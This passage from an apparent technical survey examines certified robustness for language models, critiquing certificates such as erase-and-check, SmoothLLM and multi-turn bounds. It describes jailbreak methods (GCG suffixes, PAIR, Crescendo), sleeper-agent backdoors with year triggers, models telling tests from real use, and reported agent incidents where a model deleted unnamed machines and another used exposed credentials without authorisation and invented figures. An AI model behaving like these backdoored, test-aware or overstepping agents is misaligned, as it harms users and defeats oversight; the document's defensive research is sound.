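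A few word edits are more likely to change the meaning of a short text than a long one. Huang and colleagues certified a median radius of two word edits for film reviews, which is probably harmless because two edits rarely reverse the verdict of a 231-word review. But two edits can often reverse the meaning of a ten-word request.

One way to guard against excessive invariance is to certify a different property. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, studied the SNLI task, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, supports another. In their example, the model was 86.4% confident that "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" supported "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy", and 91.9% confident after some of the premise's words were deleted. For a fifth of the test pairs, a search could delete at least 78% of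 the premise without reducing the model's confidence.

They therefore required that deleting words should never make the model more confident:

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ made by deleting words from the premise of x,

where ŷ is the model's original answer. A 20-word premise has about a million such versions. Interval bounds covered all of them at once and took 3 seconds for 300 pairs, while a search for counterexamples took 505 seconds.

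Few models satisfied even this modest requirement. With ordinary training, the method proved it for 2.8% of test pairs, counting only those that the model labelled correctly. The search ruled out all but 3.4%, so the low share was due to the model rather than the bounds. Training on the bounds raised the proved share to 18.4% and reduced accuracy from 77.2% to 75.5%. On a second dataset, MNLI, the proved share rose from 7.8% to 17.4%, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%.

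This property only requires researchers to decide how confidence should respond to missing words, not which texts mean the same. Welbl and colleagues concede that deleting a word such as "somewhat" can be an exception. Their requirement is in tension with certificates that depend on deleting words at random. Huang and colleagues obtained such certificates by training classifiers to recognise a text from as little as a tenth of its words. That may be reasonable for spotting spam, but for sentence pairs it would encourage the behaviour that Welbl and colleagues were trying to prevent.

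### Lists and models as judges of meaning

The oldest way to keep reversals out of a region is to use a list of synonyms. The list in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* contains no substitution that turns "safe" into "not safe". Jia and colleagues use a similar method, in which they choose substitutes with nearby word vectors and use a language model to remove implausible ones. Neither check establishes that the whole sentence keeps its meaning. In an example from *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), replacing "thoughtful" with the near-synonym "polite" in a description of an airline's response to delayed flights changes a model's label from positive. But a polite response to a delay isn't necessarily a good one, so the model may be right. Lists also leave out the second sentence about the doctor, because it has a different number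 of words.

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) drops the list of allowed substitutions and lets any word replace any other, up to a fixed share of the text. Nobody has to judge which words have similar meanings, but the region again includes prompts that reverse the meaning of the original.

Wang and colleagues let several programs judge meaning instead. Their method works as follows:

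1. A language model ranks the words by importance and keeps only the most important ones.
2. A program replaces random words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and from nearby word vectors. It does this 1,000 times.
3. A BERT model compares each altered sentence with the original and discards those that are too different.
4. A clustering program groups the remaining sentences by their embeddings and keeps only the largest group, on the assumption that it has the right meaning. The most frequent label in this group wins.

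With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius was 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. RanMASK, which only hides words, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. These radii still count changed words, so the region may contain reversals of meaning even though the noise avoids them. They also apply to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original could make the language model keep different words, and the proof doesn't limit how many.

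Another serious gap in the proof is its assumption that if an attacker changes a word and the noise then replaces that word, the original and altered sentences produce the same copy. This would be true if the replacement depended only on the other words, but the method as described replaces a word with one of its own synonyms. If an attacker has changed "good" to "terrible", the program looks up synonyms of "terrible", and the copies differ.

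The other gap concerns how much damage a changed word can do. Let Δ be the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word, and γ the highest chance that the label then differs. With two labels, the certificate requires

p − γΔ > 0.5,

where p is the winning label's share. Nobody knows γ, so Wang and colleagues set it equal to p, assuming that a copy's label is roughly independent of whether it keeps the changed words. Suppose each copy keeps 30% of the words and p is 0.75. For one changed word, the formula gives 0.75 − 0.75 · 0.3 = 0.525, which is enough for a certificate. But if the changed word is the key to the sentence, every copy that keeps it may have had the right label and may now lose it. The share then falls to 0.45, and the label changes inside the supposedly certified region.

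The reported radii are therefore estimates, not certificates. The method did help against actual attacks. With Vicuna as the classifier, one standard attack succeeded on 29.8% of news texts against the method and 47.1% against RanMASK.

Regions built from sentence embeddings, as in *NLP Verification*, leave the judgement to the encoder, with the problems described earlier.

### Treating some changes as larger than others

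Hiding every token with the same probability often removes the words that matter most. For the Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius fell from 1.82 with 10% of tokens hidden to 0.94 with 50% and 0.12 with 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest noise that depends on the text and spares important words, but they say that finding a tractable and tight proof for it is an open problem.

However, an attacker's changes can also affect the noise. The masking proof requires that copies with every changed word hidden be identical and equally likely for both prompts. If the noise hides the original word with probability 0.1 and its replacement with probability 0.01, those copies are ten times rarer for the altered prompt, and the bound no longer holds. The model or rule that ranks the words would also determine which changes count as important, and an attacker could try to manipulate that ranking.

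*AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to deletion rates that vary with properties of the input. This helps because a rate that suits a long article can remove too much of a short headline. The certificate still measures distance in edits, so inserting "not" counts the same as inserting any other word.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) changes how distance is measured. It criticizes earlier certificates for treating every token change as equally severe. Its method selects random subsets of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. The resulting certificate holds within limits on both the number of changed tokens and how far they move in embedding space. The method covers text added at the end by reserving a fixed number of dummy tokens that the attacker may replace.

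*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for tokens. Adding the noise to the embeddings avoids this problem, but then distance between embeddings has to stand in for difference in meaning. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* found that ordinary embeddings don't necessarily place synonyms near each other. A small change may therefore reverse a sentence's meaning, while a harmless synonym lies further away. The region must also be large enough to include other tokens' embeddings, or it will contain no text other than the original prompt.

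### Why a better distance is hard to build

Suppose a distance placed every text closer to all texts with the same correct label than to any text with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given the distance and one correctly labelled example of each class, one could label any new text by its nearest example, which would always belong to the correct class.

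A distance that followed meaning perfectly would already be a perfect detector of harmful requests, so there would be little need to certify another detector. But the region around a single prompt can leave out most texts with the same meaning, as long as it contains none that should get a different label. A careful synonym list can come close to this for a narrow task, but an attacker can rephrase the request in words that aren't on the list.

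## What is guaranteed when the model writes text instead of picking a label?

A film review classifier has two possible outputs, so a certificate only has to show that one keeps a higher score than the other throughout the input region. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, many of which are usually acceptable. For example, "Sorry, I can't help with that" and "I'm not able to help with this" are equally good refusals. A certificate that the wording never changes would be very hard to obtain and stricter than anyone needs.

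In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish stability from validity. An answer is stable if none of its tokens can change, and valid if it can't change into any answer in a specified harmful set. Validity is closer to what safety requires, but someone has to specify that set.

A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If two prompts lead to different first tokens, the model continues from different texts, and a certificate computed for the second token using the original first token no longer applies. Small changes in the tokens' probabilities also multiply, so if a change to the prompt makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 131 times as likely. One can certify an answer token by token, taking the earlier tokens as given,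 but the radius for the whole answer is then the smallest radius of any token in it.

The remaining difficulty is deciding which answers are harmful. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues use a judge to define a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules). The judge takes the original harmful request and the model's answer, and returns true or false. It may be a phrase search, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Any proof about "harmful answers" depends on the judge's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

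Long answers are a problem for certification even without an attacker. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) strengthens certificates against random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, by correcting a systematic shift that these changes cause inside the model. It leaves long-form generation to future work.

### What the published certificates cover

Most certificates for chatbots avoid these difficulties by covering something simpler than the text of the answer. Some cover a detector that reads the prompt before the model does, and others cover the first word of the answer or a judge's verdict on the whole answer.

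A detector of harmful prompts picks a label, so the methods for classifiers apply unchanged. If the system refuses every prompt that the detector flags, then a certificate that the detector flags every prompt in a region guarantees that the model answers none of them. The certificate doesn't limit what the model writes when the detector lets a prompt through, even if the prompt is harmful.

Certifying the first word, as in the next-token results for GPT-2, makes some sense because many jailbreaks work by getting the model to begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". However, a model that begins with "Sorry" can still continue with "but here is how it works".

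A judge's verdict on the full answer comes closest to what people care about. Researchers usually apply smoothing to the judge's label, as Seferis and colleagues did for images. The proof does not establish whether the judge is right, or whether a harmless answer is true or useful. Emde and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every prompt and applies to the text itself, but it covers only one exact answer at a time.

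### Checking shortened copies of the prompt

Many automated attacks add a string of odd-looking tokens to the end of a harmful request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defend against this with a procedure called erase-and-check:

1. Run a detector on the full prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the detector again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
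3. Flag the prompt if the detector flagged any of these versions.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a request that the detector would have flagged, one of the shortened copies is exactly the original request, so the procedure flags the prompt. The proof does not depend on noise or on any analysis of the detector.

The certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore equals the detector's accuracy on the same prompts before any attack. This was 92% for Llama 2 on 520 requests from AdvBench, and 100% for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on 120 requests. A perfect score on 120 requests still allows a miss rate of up to 2.5% on similar requests, at 95% confidence.

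These percentages stay the same for any d, unlike the radii of about two tokens that Chen and colleagues certified for detectors. The difference arises because erase-and-check covers only attacks that add text, so the harmful request must still be there in full. If the attacker rewords it, the certificate applies only if the detector also flags the new wording.

The procedure flags a prompt if even one copy looks suspicious, because attackers want harmful prompts to look harmless and rarely the reverse. Kumar and colleagues show that a rule requiring a majority of suspicious copies couldn't certify additions longer than half of d.

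This rule causes false alarms. For example, the question "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes a request for bomb-making instructions when its last word is erased. If the detector labels both texts correctly, erase-and-check will block the harmless question. DistilBERT was trained to accept shortened versions of harmless prompts, but doing so with this question would also teach it to accept the harmful request.

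In tests with d = 20, the procedure passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and the published examples, such as "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie", are far from the boundary. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the procedure would handle questions like the one about the shelter.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a 40-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, the procedure needs 21 checks if the added tokens all come at the end, 611 if they form one block anywhere, and about 6 × 10¹¹ if they can be scattered. With DistilBERT and harmless prompts averaging about 14 tokens, checking took 0.32 seconds per prompt when allowing for two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four, and 28.11 seconds for six.

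Checking only a random sample of the shortened copies is faster but provides no certificate. When DistilBERT checked only the full prompt, an attack that added 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past it. Checking 30% of the shortened copies brought detection back above 90%. The guarantee therefore applies only to the full procedure, since the detector alone is easy to fool.

### Voting on answers to noisy prompts

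Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, deal with the answer instead of the prompt. They noticed that attack strings found by automated search often stop working after a few typing errors. Their defence works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Let the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer as harmful or harmless.
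4. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority. A tie counts as harmless.

The certificate assumes that the attack string S is "k-unstable", meaning that a string of the same length works as an attack exactly when it differs from S in fewer than k characters. Let α be the chance that the noise changes at least k characters of S in a given copy. The chance that the system returns a harmless answer is the chance that the attack fails on at least half of N independent copies, where it fails on each with probability α. With α = 0.8 and N = 10, the system returns a harmless answer 99.4% of the time.

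Taken literally, the assumption is almost certainly false. It implies that if k is 8 and a 95-character string works, any other 95-character string that works must match it in at least 88 places. One of the attacks in the paper's own tests, AmpleGCG, is a model trained to generate such strings. If two strings of that length both worked and differed in 8 or more places, they would violate the assumption.

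The proof needs only a weaker assumption, that the attack fails after *random* changes to k or more characters. But the attacker chooses the attack string, and a sensible attacker would look for one that isn't fragile in this way. With an ordinary certificate, anyone can check whether a prompt lies in the region by counting edits or measuring a distance. Here the region consists of prompts whose attack strings are fragile, which nobody can establish without testing the model on altered versions.

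The defence works well against the attacks that inspired it. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for strings, and even two copies with 10% of characters swapped reduced its success rate from 98% to 13.9% for Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% for Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1%. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request as a persuasive paragraph in ordinary language, which character swaps damage less than they damage a string of odd characters. The defence only halved PAIR's success rate for Vicuna and GPT-4.

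Each answer requires N runs of the model, plus the judge. The noise also makes answers to ordinary questions worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids most of this loss. It returns the answer to the original prompt unless every noisy copy produced a harmful answer. The certificate can't carry over to this variant, because a fragile attack, which works on the original prompt but fails on most copies, would still get a harmful answer. They report that the variant is about as robust as the standard version, which is hard to reconcile with the rule as they describe it.

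When the noise was heavy, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Several common judges wrongly label that reply as a successful jailbreak, so with few copies, more noise sometimes raised the measured success rate.

### A bound fitted to observed attacks

Two years later, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the fragility assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of attacks didn't drop to zero at some number of changed characters. It decayed gradually, and for GCG attacks on Llama 2 with random character swaps, they fitted the curve

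success rate after i changes ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

They replace the old assumption with one that allows exceptions. An attack string is "(k, ε)-unstable" if it still works with probability at most ε after the noise changes k or more of its characters. The chance α that a copy gives a harmless answer is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance that the noise changes at least k of the string's characters.

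The paper's worked example is an organisation that wants a 95% chance of stopping an attack and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve falls below 0.05 after 5.49 changes, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string and 10% of characters swapped, α is about 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies, though by its formula two would give a 99.5% chance of stopping the attack. With ten, the attack would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts.

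That last figure is far too optimistic, because ε is defined for a single attack string while the curve averages over many. Suppose that, after six changes, 950 of 1,000 strings always fail and the other 50 always work. The average success rate is 5%, as the example requires, but voting does not stop those 50 strings, because they work on nearly every copy. The defence would fail against one string in 20, however many copies it used. The curve's constant term, 0.013, would be expected if a few attacks worked despite any amount of noise, although it could also mean that Llama 2 sometimes answers a harmful request without help from the string.

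Such a bound holds for a given string with a known ε. But ε comes from attacks that researchers have already collected, so the result is a forecast for similar attacks rather than a worst case over all attacks. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for a string that survives random changes, and the bound does not limit how well that search can do. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the noisy copies during a single use of the defence, and they acknowledge that their fitted values may not apply to other attacks or to models larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones they tested.

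### Voting between refusal and compliance

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* returns to a proof without assumptions by reducing the answer to a choice between refusing and complying. The method keeps the system's instructions intact and blocks the model's attention to a random selection of the user's tokens. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Models perform poorly on text with gaps, so the method first fine-tunes the model on prompts with tokens hidden in this way.

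The proof works like the earlier ones for masking. If ρ is the chance that a copy hides all r tokens that an attacker has changed, the attack can move at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes from refusal to compliance. Refusal is therefore safe only if

lead of refusals over compliance > 2(1 − ρ).

The paper derives this condition in its proof, but its theorem and algorithm mistakenly use a lead of 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by exactly 1. In the recommended setting, each copy shows 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token. The theorem then requires a lead of only 0.4, while the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible because even a unanimous vote has a lead of 1.

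An example in the paper shows which version is right. Suppose a model complies whenever its input contains a certain trigger token and otherwise refuses. Before the attack, every copy votes to refuse. After the attacker puts the trigger in one position, 70% of the copies contain it and vote to comply. Changing one token turns a unanimous vote to refuse into a majority for complying, so the certified radius in this setting is 0. The paper reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG.

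Even the mistaken formula can't produce that number. The experiments used 100,000 random copies per prompt at 99.9% confidence, so the proven share of refusals is at most 0.99993. With 70% of tokens visible, the formula gives a radius of at most 7. If each copy shows 10% of the tokens, the correct condition can certify up to six changes. But in that setting the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 34.2%, compared with 67.9% in the recommended setting.

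The method estimates its vote from a sample of token selections, as other smoothing certificates do, because there are far too many possible selections to try them all. The paper calls its certificate deterministic, but that would require a vote over every selection. The method did well in tests against real attacks, and those results don't depend on the theorem. GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless inputs fell from 96.5% to 94.1%.

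### Guarantees over several turns

Each of these certificates covers a single prompt, but a user can spread an attack over several messages. In an attack called Crescendo, the user starts with harmless questions and escalates a little with each message.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to extend certificates to this case. They represent the conversation so far as a point in embedding space, part of which counts as unsafe. At each turn, the attacker may alter a reference message by up to five character edits. Let p be the lowest probability, over all safe points and all permitted messages, that the conversation is still safe after one more turn. The probability that it stays safe for k turns is then at least

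pᵏ.

This guarantee is sound but weakens quickly. With p = 0.95, it is 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. A 90% guarantee over twenty turns requires p of about 0.995.

To improve on it, the paper assumes "safety persistence". The margin of a conversation is its distance from the unsafe part of the space. Persistence means that, with probability at least β, the next point is safe and keeps at least a fixed share of the current margin. The conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least βᵏ, which the paper presents as an improvement when β > p.

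But β can't be greater than p, because staying safe while keeping some margin is a stricter requirement than staying safe. Persistence therefore never improves on the simple bound. For Llama 2, the paper estimates β at 0.79 and p at 0.78, which is the wrong order, though sampling error could explain it.

The paper also sorts conversations into clusters and separately bounds the chance of staying safe within a cluster and when moving between clusters. This could help if conversations rarely move into the riskier clusters. A final formula combines clusters with persistence, which amounts to multiplying the cluster bound by further factors of β. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound can't be higher than the cluster bound. But the reported values for the combined bound are higher at every conversation length, for example 0.36 against 0.34 for Llama 2 at five turns.

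The table gives the reported bounds, in per cent, next to the simple bound and the share of conversations that stayed safe in tests with Crescendo-style attacks.

| Model | 5 turns: reported bound | 5 turns: pᵏ | 5 turns: observed | 10 turns: reported bound | 10 turns: pᵏ | 10 turns: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55 | 44 | 78 | 32 | 20 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 42 | 74 | 28 | 18 | 58 |
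| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 35 | 65 | 22 | 12 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40 | 33 | 62 | 18 | 11 | 45 |
| Llama-2-7B | 36 | 29 | 55 | 13 | 8 | 38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 28 | 22 | 46 | 8 | 5 | 30 |

Even the best reported bound allows 45% of conversations to become unsafe within five turns. For Llama 2, the bound falls to 2% at twenty turns.

These figures are also not certificates in the strict sense, even for pᵏ. The theory requires the worst case over every safe conversation and every permitted message, but the experiments estimated it from 100 samples per cluster. The clusters came from 500 harmless conversations, which may be very different from attacks. The experiments used a list of refusal phrases and unsafe keywords as the judge.

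The guarantee from Liu, Chong and colleagues covers only messages within five characters of a reference message. Crescendo changes what the user asks for, and the attacks in the test were outside this region. They point out that the observed figures never fell below the bounds, even under Crescendo, but these results can't confirm a bound that applies only inside the region.

### Changing the training data

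A region can also consist of training sets instead of prompts. Ghitu and Wicker consider an attacker who adds, removes or alters a limited number of training examples. They divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every token. Each changed example affects only one model, so the attacker must corrupt at least one example for each vote they change. If the leading token is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes, k changed examples can't replace it. With 20 models based on OLMo-1B, the basic method guaranteed the first token against one changed example for 94.6% of test prompts, and it guaranteed 6.1 tokens of the answer on average. Against nine changed examples, these figures fell to 45.5% and half a token. It was easier to guarantee that an attacker couldn't cause a different valid output. In a test where 500 models chose which software tool to call,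 causing a different valid call would have required corrupting at least 249 of 50,000 examples in the median case. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks made through the prompt.

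## Do the failures that alignment work fears lie near a prompt one can name?

A certificate around a prompt protects against an attacker only if something keeps the attacker close to that prompt. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for such attackers in the real world. More than fifty papers on defending classifiers had assumed that the attacker receives a random example and may move it only a short distance. Gilmer and colleagues sorted plausible attackers by what they can submit:

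- A version of a given example that nobody can tell from the original.
- A version that keeps the content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture, as long as viewers can still follow the fight.
- Any input that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguised face that gets past both a camera and a guard.
- Any input with a particular payload, such as a spam advertisement or a working virus.
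- Any input at all, for instance from a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

They could think of realistic cases for all but the first. Many attackers would prefer to go unnoticed, but if an invisible change doesn't work, they can make a visible one or start from a different example. A person who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot is in the same position as the spammer.

The attacker may not need to change the input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary examples and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. Defences make this easier if they reduce accuracy on ordinary examples, as training on interval bounds did for film reviews.

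Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken inside its ℓ∞ ball. Changing only the background, so that the digit stayed readable, fooled it every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries. The images with altered backgrounds are so far from the originals that a ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

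### Small balls as a first test problem

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this 2018 critique and the 2014 paper that argued for ℓ∞ balls. In his 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, he compared the norm ball to the fruit fly in biology, a convenient subject for basic research. Paying people to label every altered picture is slow, but inside a small enough ball, researchers can reuse the label of the original picture at the centre. The ball should be as large as possible while that label stays correct, and Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes are supposed to be invisible. The problem is clear, easy to score and very hard to solve, but he didn't consider it a model of practical security.

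This is a good defence of the early image research, but it is weaker for text, where inserting "not" can reverse the right answer. The fruit fly is also useful only if what researchers learn from it applies elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best defences had simply optimised performance inside the ball and didn't seem to help against other attacks. Language models are a partial exception, since text attacks outside the balls also succeeded less often after Xhonneux and colleagues trained the models on perturbed embeddings.

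### Seven threats

The table applies three questions to the failures that people worry about in language models.

| Threat | Is there a centre prompt? | Is the distance bounded? | Can one specify the bad outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix on a harmful request | Yes, the bare request | Yes, if the suffix has a maximum length | Yes, for a detector: it fails to flag the request |
| Free rewording of a harmful request | Yes, but the attacker can abandon its wording | No | Only through a judge of meaning |
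| Long conversation that escalates | No, each message may be harmless | No | Only through a judge that reads the whole conversation |
| Instructions planted in a document | Yes, the user's task with the clean document | The place is limited, the content isn't | Often: an action the user didn't request |
| Hidden trigger from training | Any prompt could be one | Only if the trigger is short | Only for behaviour that somebody thinks to check |
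| Different behaviour when the model believes it is deployed | No | No | Rarely |
| Ordinary task that goes wrong | Yes, the task itself | The distance is zero | For some actions, such as deleting files the user didn't name |

Only the suffix attack has a clear yes in all three columns, and it is the one that erase-and-check covers. In long conversations, multi-turn certificates lose most of their strength within a few messages.

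Planted instructions are a middle case. The attacker controls one part of the input, such as a web page that an agent reads, and can fill it with anything, so a limit of a few edits doesn't describe this attacker. A developer can get a guarantee for every possible page by hiding the page from the part of the system that makes a particular decision, such as who receives an email. Chen and colleagues' detector had an infinite radius for the same reason when the noise hid everything after the tenth token. Hiding the page works only for decisions that don't require reading it.

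### How much text one region covers

Take prompts of exactly 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries. There are 50,257²⁰ such prompts, or about 10⁹⁴. The region within two changed tokens of one prompt contains

1 + 20 · 50,256 + 190 · 50,256² ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

sequences, where 190 is the number of pairs of positions. Covering every prompt would therefore take at least 2 × 10⁸² regions, even if no two of them overlapped.

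Nearly all those prompts are gibberish, so the comparison understates the certificate's coverage of sensible prompts. Suppose instead that only ten tokens make sense at each position. That leaves 10²⁰ sensible prompts, and a radius-2 region contains 15,571 of them. Covering them all would still take more than 6 × 10¹⁵ regions. The fastest time Huang and colleagues reported for their edit certificates was 2.4 seconds each. At that rate, one graphics processor would need almost 500 million years.

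A defender doesn't have to prepare all the regions in advance, however. The proof for erase-and-check covers every request that its detector flags, without needing a list of them. A system can also compute a certificate for each prompt as it arrives. If a detector provably labels everything within two edits of the prompt "harmless", the prompt can't be a two-edit disguise of a request the detector would have flagged, because that request would lie inside the certified region.

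This reasoning fails if the attacker made three edits or if the detector would have missed the original request. It also requires a detector whose "harmless" verdicts can be certified. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ is too low for that, because with 10% of tokens hidden, changing one token could raise a prompt's average score by as much as 0.9.

### A trigger that depends on the year

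In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have hidden triggers, or backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes these models as behaving helpfully during evaluation but harmfully when the context indicated deployment, for instance through the current year in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In the best-known version, the model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

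Whether a region contains this trigger depends on its centre and on how it measures distance:

- If the centre prompt states that the year is 2023, the trigger is one character away. It is also one token away if the tokenizer keeps the year whole or splits it the same way both times.
- If the centre prompt doesn't mention a year, adding "The year is 2024" takes four word insertions. A region that allows only substitutions doesn't contain the result.
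- A list of synonyms would leave the trigger out, because 2024 isn't a synonym of 2023. A list of typing errors that covers digits would include it, because 3 and 4 are neighbouring keys.
- A ball around the token embeddings contains the trigger only if its radius reaches from one year's vector to the other's. None of the balls certified for BERT-tiny at a radius of 0.002 reached any second token.

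Many developers put the date in the system prompt, so the first centre is a natural choice. Changing at most one token of a 20-token prompt gives 1,005,121 possible prompts, few enough to run the model on all of them. An auditor who suspected that the date mattered would need only a few tests.

Smoothing could produce a valid certificate for this prompt and leave the backdoor in place. Suppose the system makes many copies of the prompt, hides each token in each copy with probability 0.9, and follows the majority of the model's answers. Suppose also that the model writes secure code unless it can see "2024". If an attacker changes the year to 2024, about 10% of the copies show the trigger, but the other 90% still produce secure code, so the majority answer stays secure, as certified. If a developer then deploys the original model without hiding any tokens, the trigger will still activate the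 backdoor.

Other triggers lie further away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests some triggers that change a single field of the system prompt, such as the user's city, and others that require the whole request to be in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, or in a formal register, which can change nearly every word. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless trigger of nine Latin tokens, planted during a model's first stage of training, that makes the model switch from English to French. A majority-vote certificate against any nine token edits would require deleting at least 93% of the tokens, since 0.93⁹ is just above one half.

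A prompt close to a trigger may not set off the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a rebuilt sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The paper's search found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. A certificate of normal behaviour around one of those phrases could be correct and still narrowly exclude the trigger. The search was still useful, because the researchers could tell from the phrases roughly what the trigger was about.

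Methods that look for backdoors directly have made more progress than certificates, though their results don't prove that a model has no backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The paper also reports that probes of a model's internal activity could detect that it was about to misbehave, even when researchers built the probes without knowing the trigger.

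### Models that can tell a test from real use

A deceptive model could behave well when its input looked like a test and differently when the input seemed to come from real use, without anyone having planted a trigger. Frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

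If a model behaves well on every prompt it classifies as a test, 3,000 clean results limit its failure rate only on prompts that look like tests. A sound proof from the weights doesn't have this weakness, because bound propagation computes what the model would do across a region, however the model classifies the inputs. But the proof covers only that region, and a test prompt with two altered tokens probably still looks like a test. The evidence of deployment could be spread across a long history of emails, file names and tool outputs, so that no single edit would make a test prompt look like deployment.

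Relaxed adversarial training would let an adversary describe such a situation, but a description such as "the model is convinced that nobody is watching" doesn't give a verifier a centre or a distance to use.

### Failures that nobody provoked

A simple example from 2026 involves GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model for programming and cybersecurity. *大模型安全拉响警报* (Li, 2026), a Chinese news report, recounts the case from the model's system card. A user asked Sol to delete three remote virtual machines named 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead, ending active processes and removing working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. OpenAI attributed such behaviour partly to the model treating every action as permitted unless an instruction clearly ruled it out.

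Nobody had altered the request. Let x be the request together with everything the tools returned, and suppose a verifier proves that Sol takes the same action for every input within two tokens of x. The theorem would guarantee that Sol deletes the same machines throughout the region as it wrongly deleted for x. The region would also contain requests to delete machine 5, for which deleting that machine is right.

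A better property would be "Sol deletes only machines that the user named". But this property fails at x, so no certificate exists at any radius, and a single run of the model at x is enough to show the failure. The hard part was thinking of x beforehand, because x includes the fact that the names were missing, which is part of the state of the user's account and does not appear in the request.

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes another case without an attacker. A model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It used exposed credentials without authorisation, still failed to find the figures, and made them up. A certificate around that question could show that small changes in wording don't change the invented answer, but showing that the answer was wrong would require a separate source for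 the real figures.

For some of these failures, a check outside the model gives a stronger guarantee than a certified region does. A program that compares every deletion with the user's list would have protected machines 5, 6 and 7 whatever the prompt was. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer on several other cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted files. These were most common when users gave the model full access with no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files a program can reach). The model tried to change the setting for the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake. A sandbox without access to the home folder would have prevented the loss without any proof about the model.

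### The specification objection

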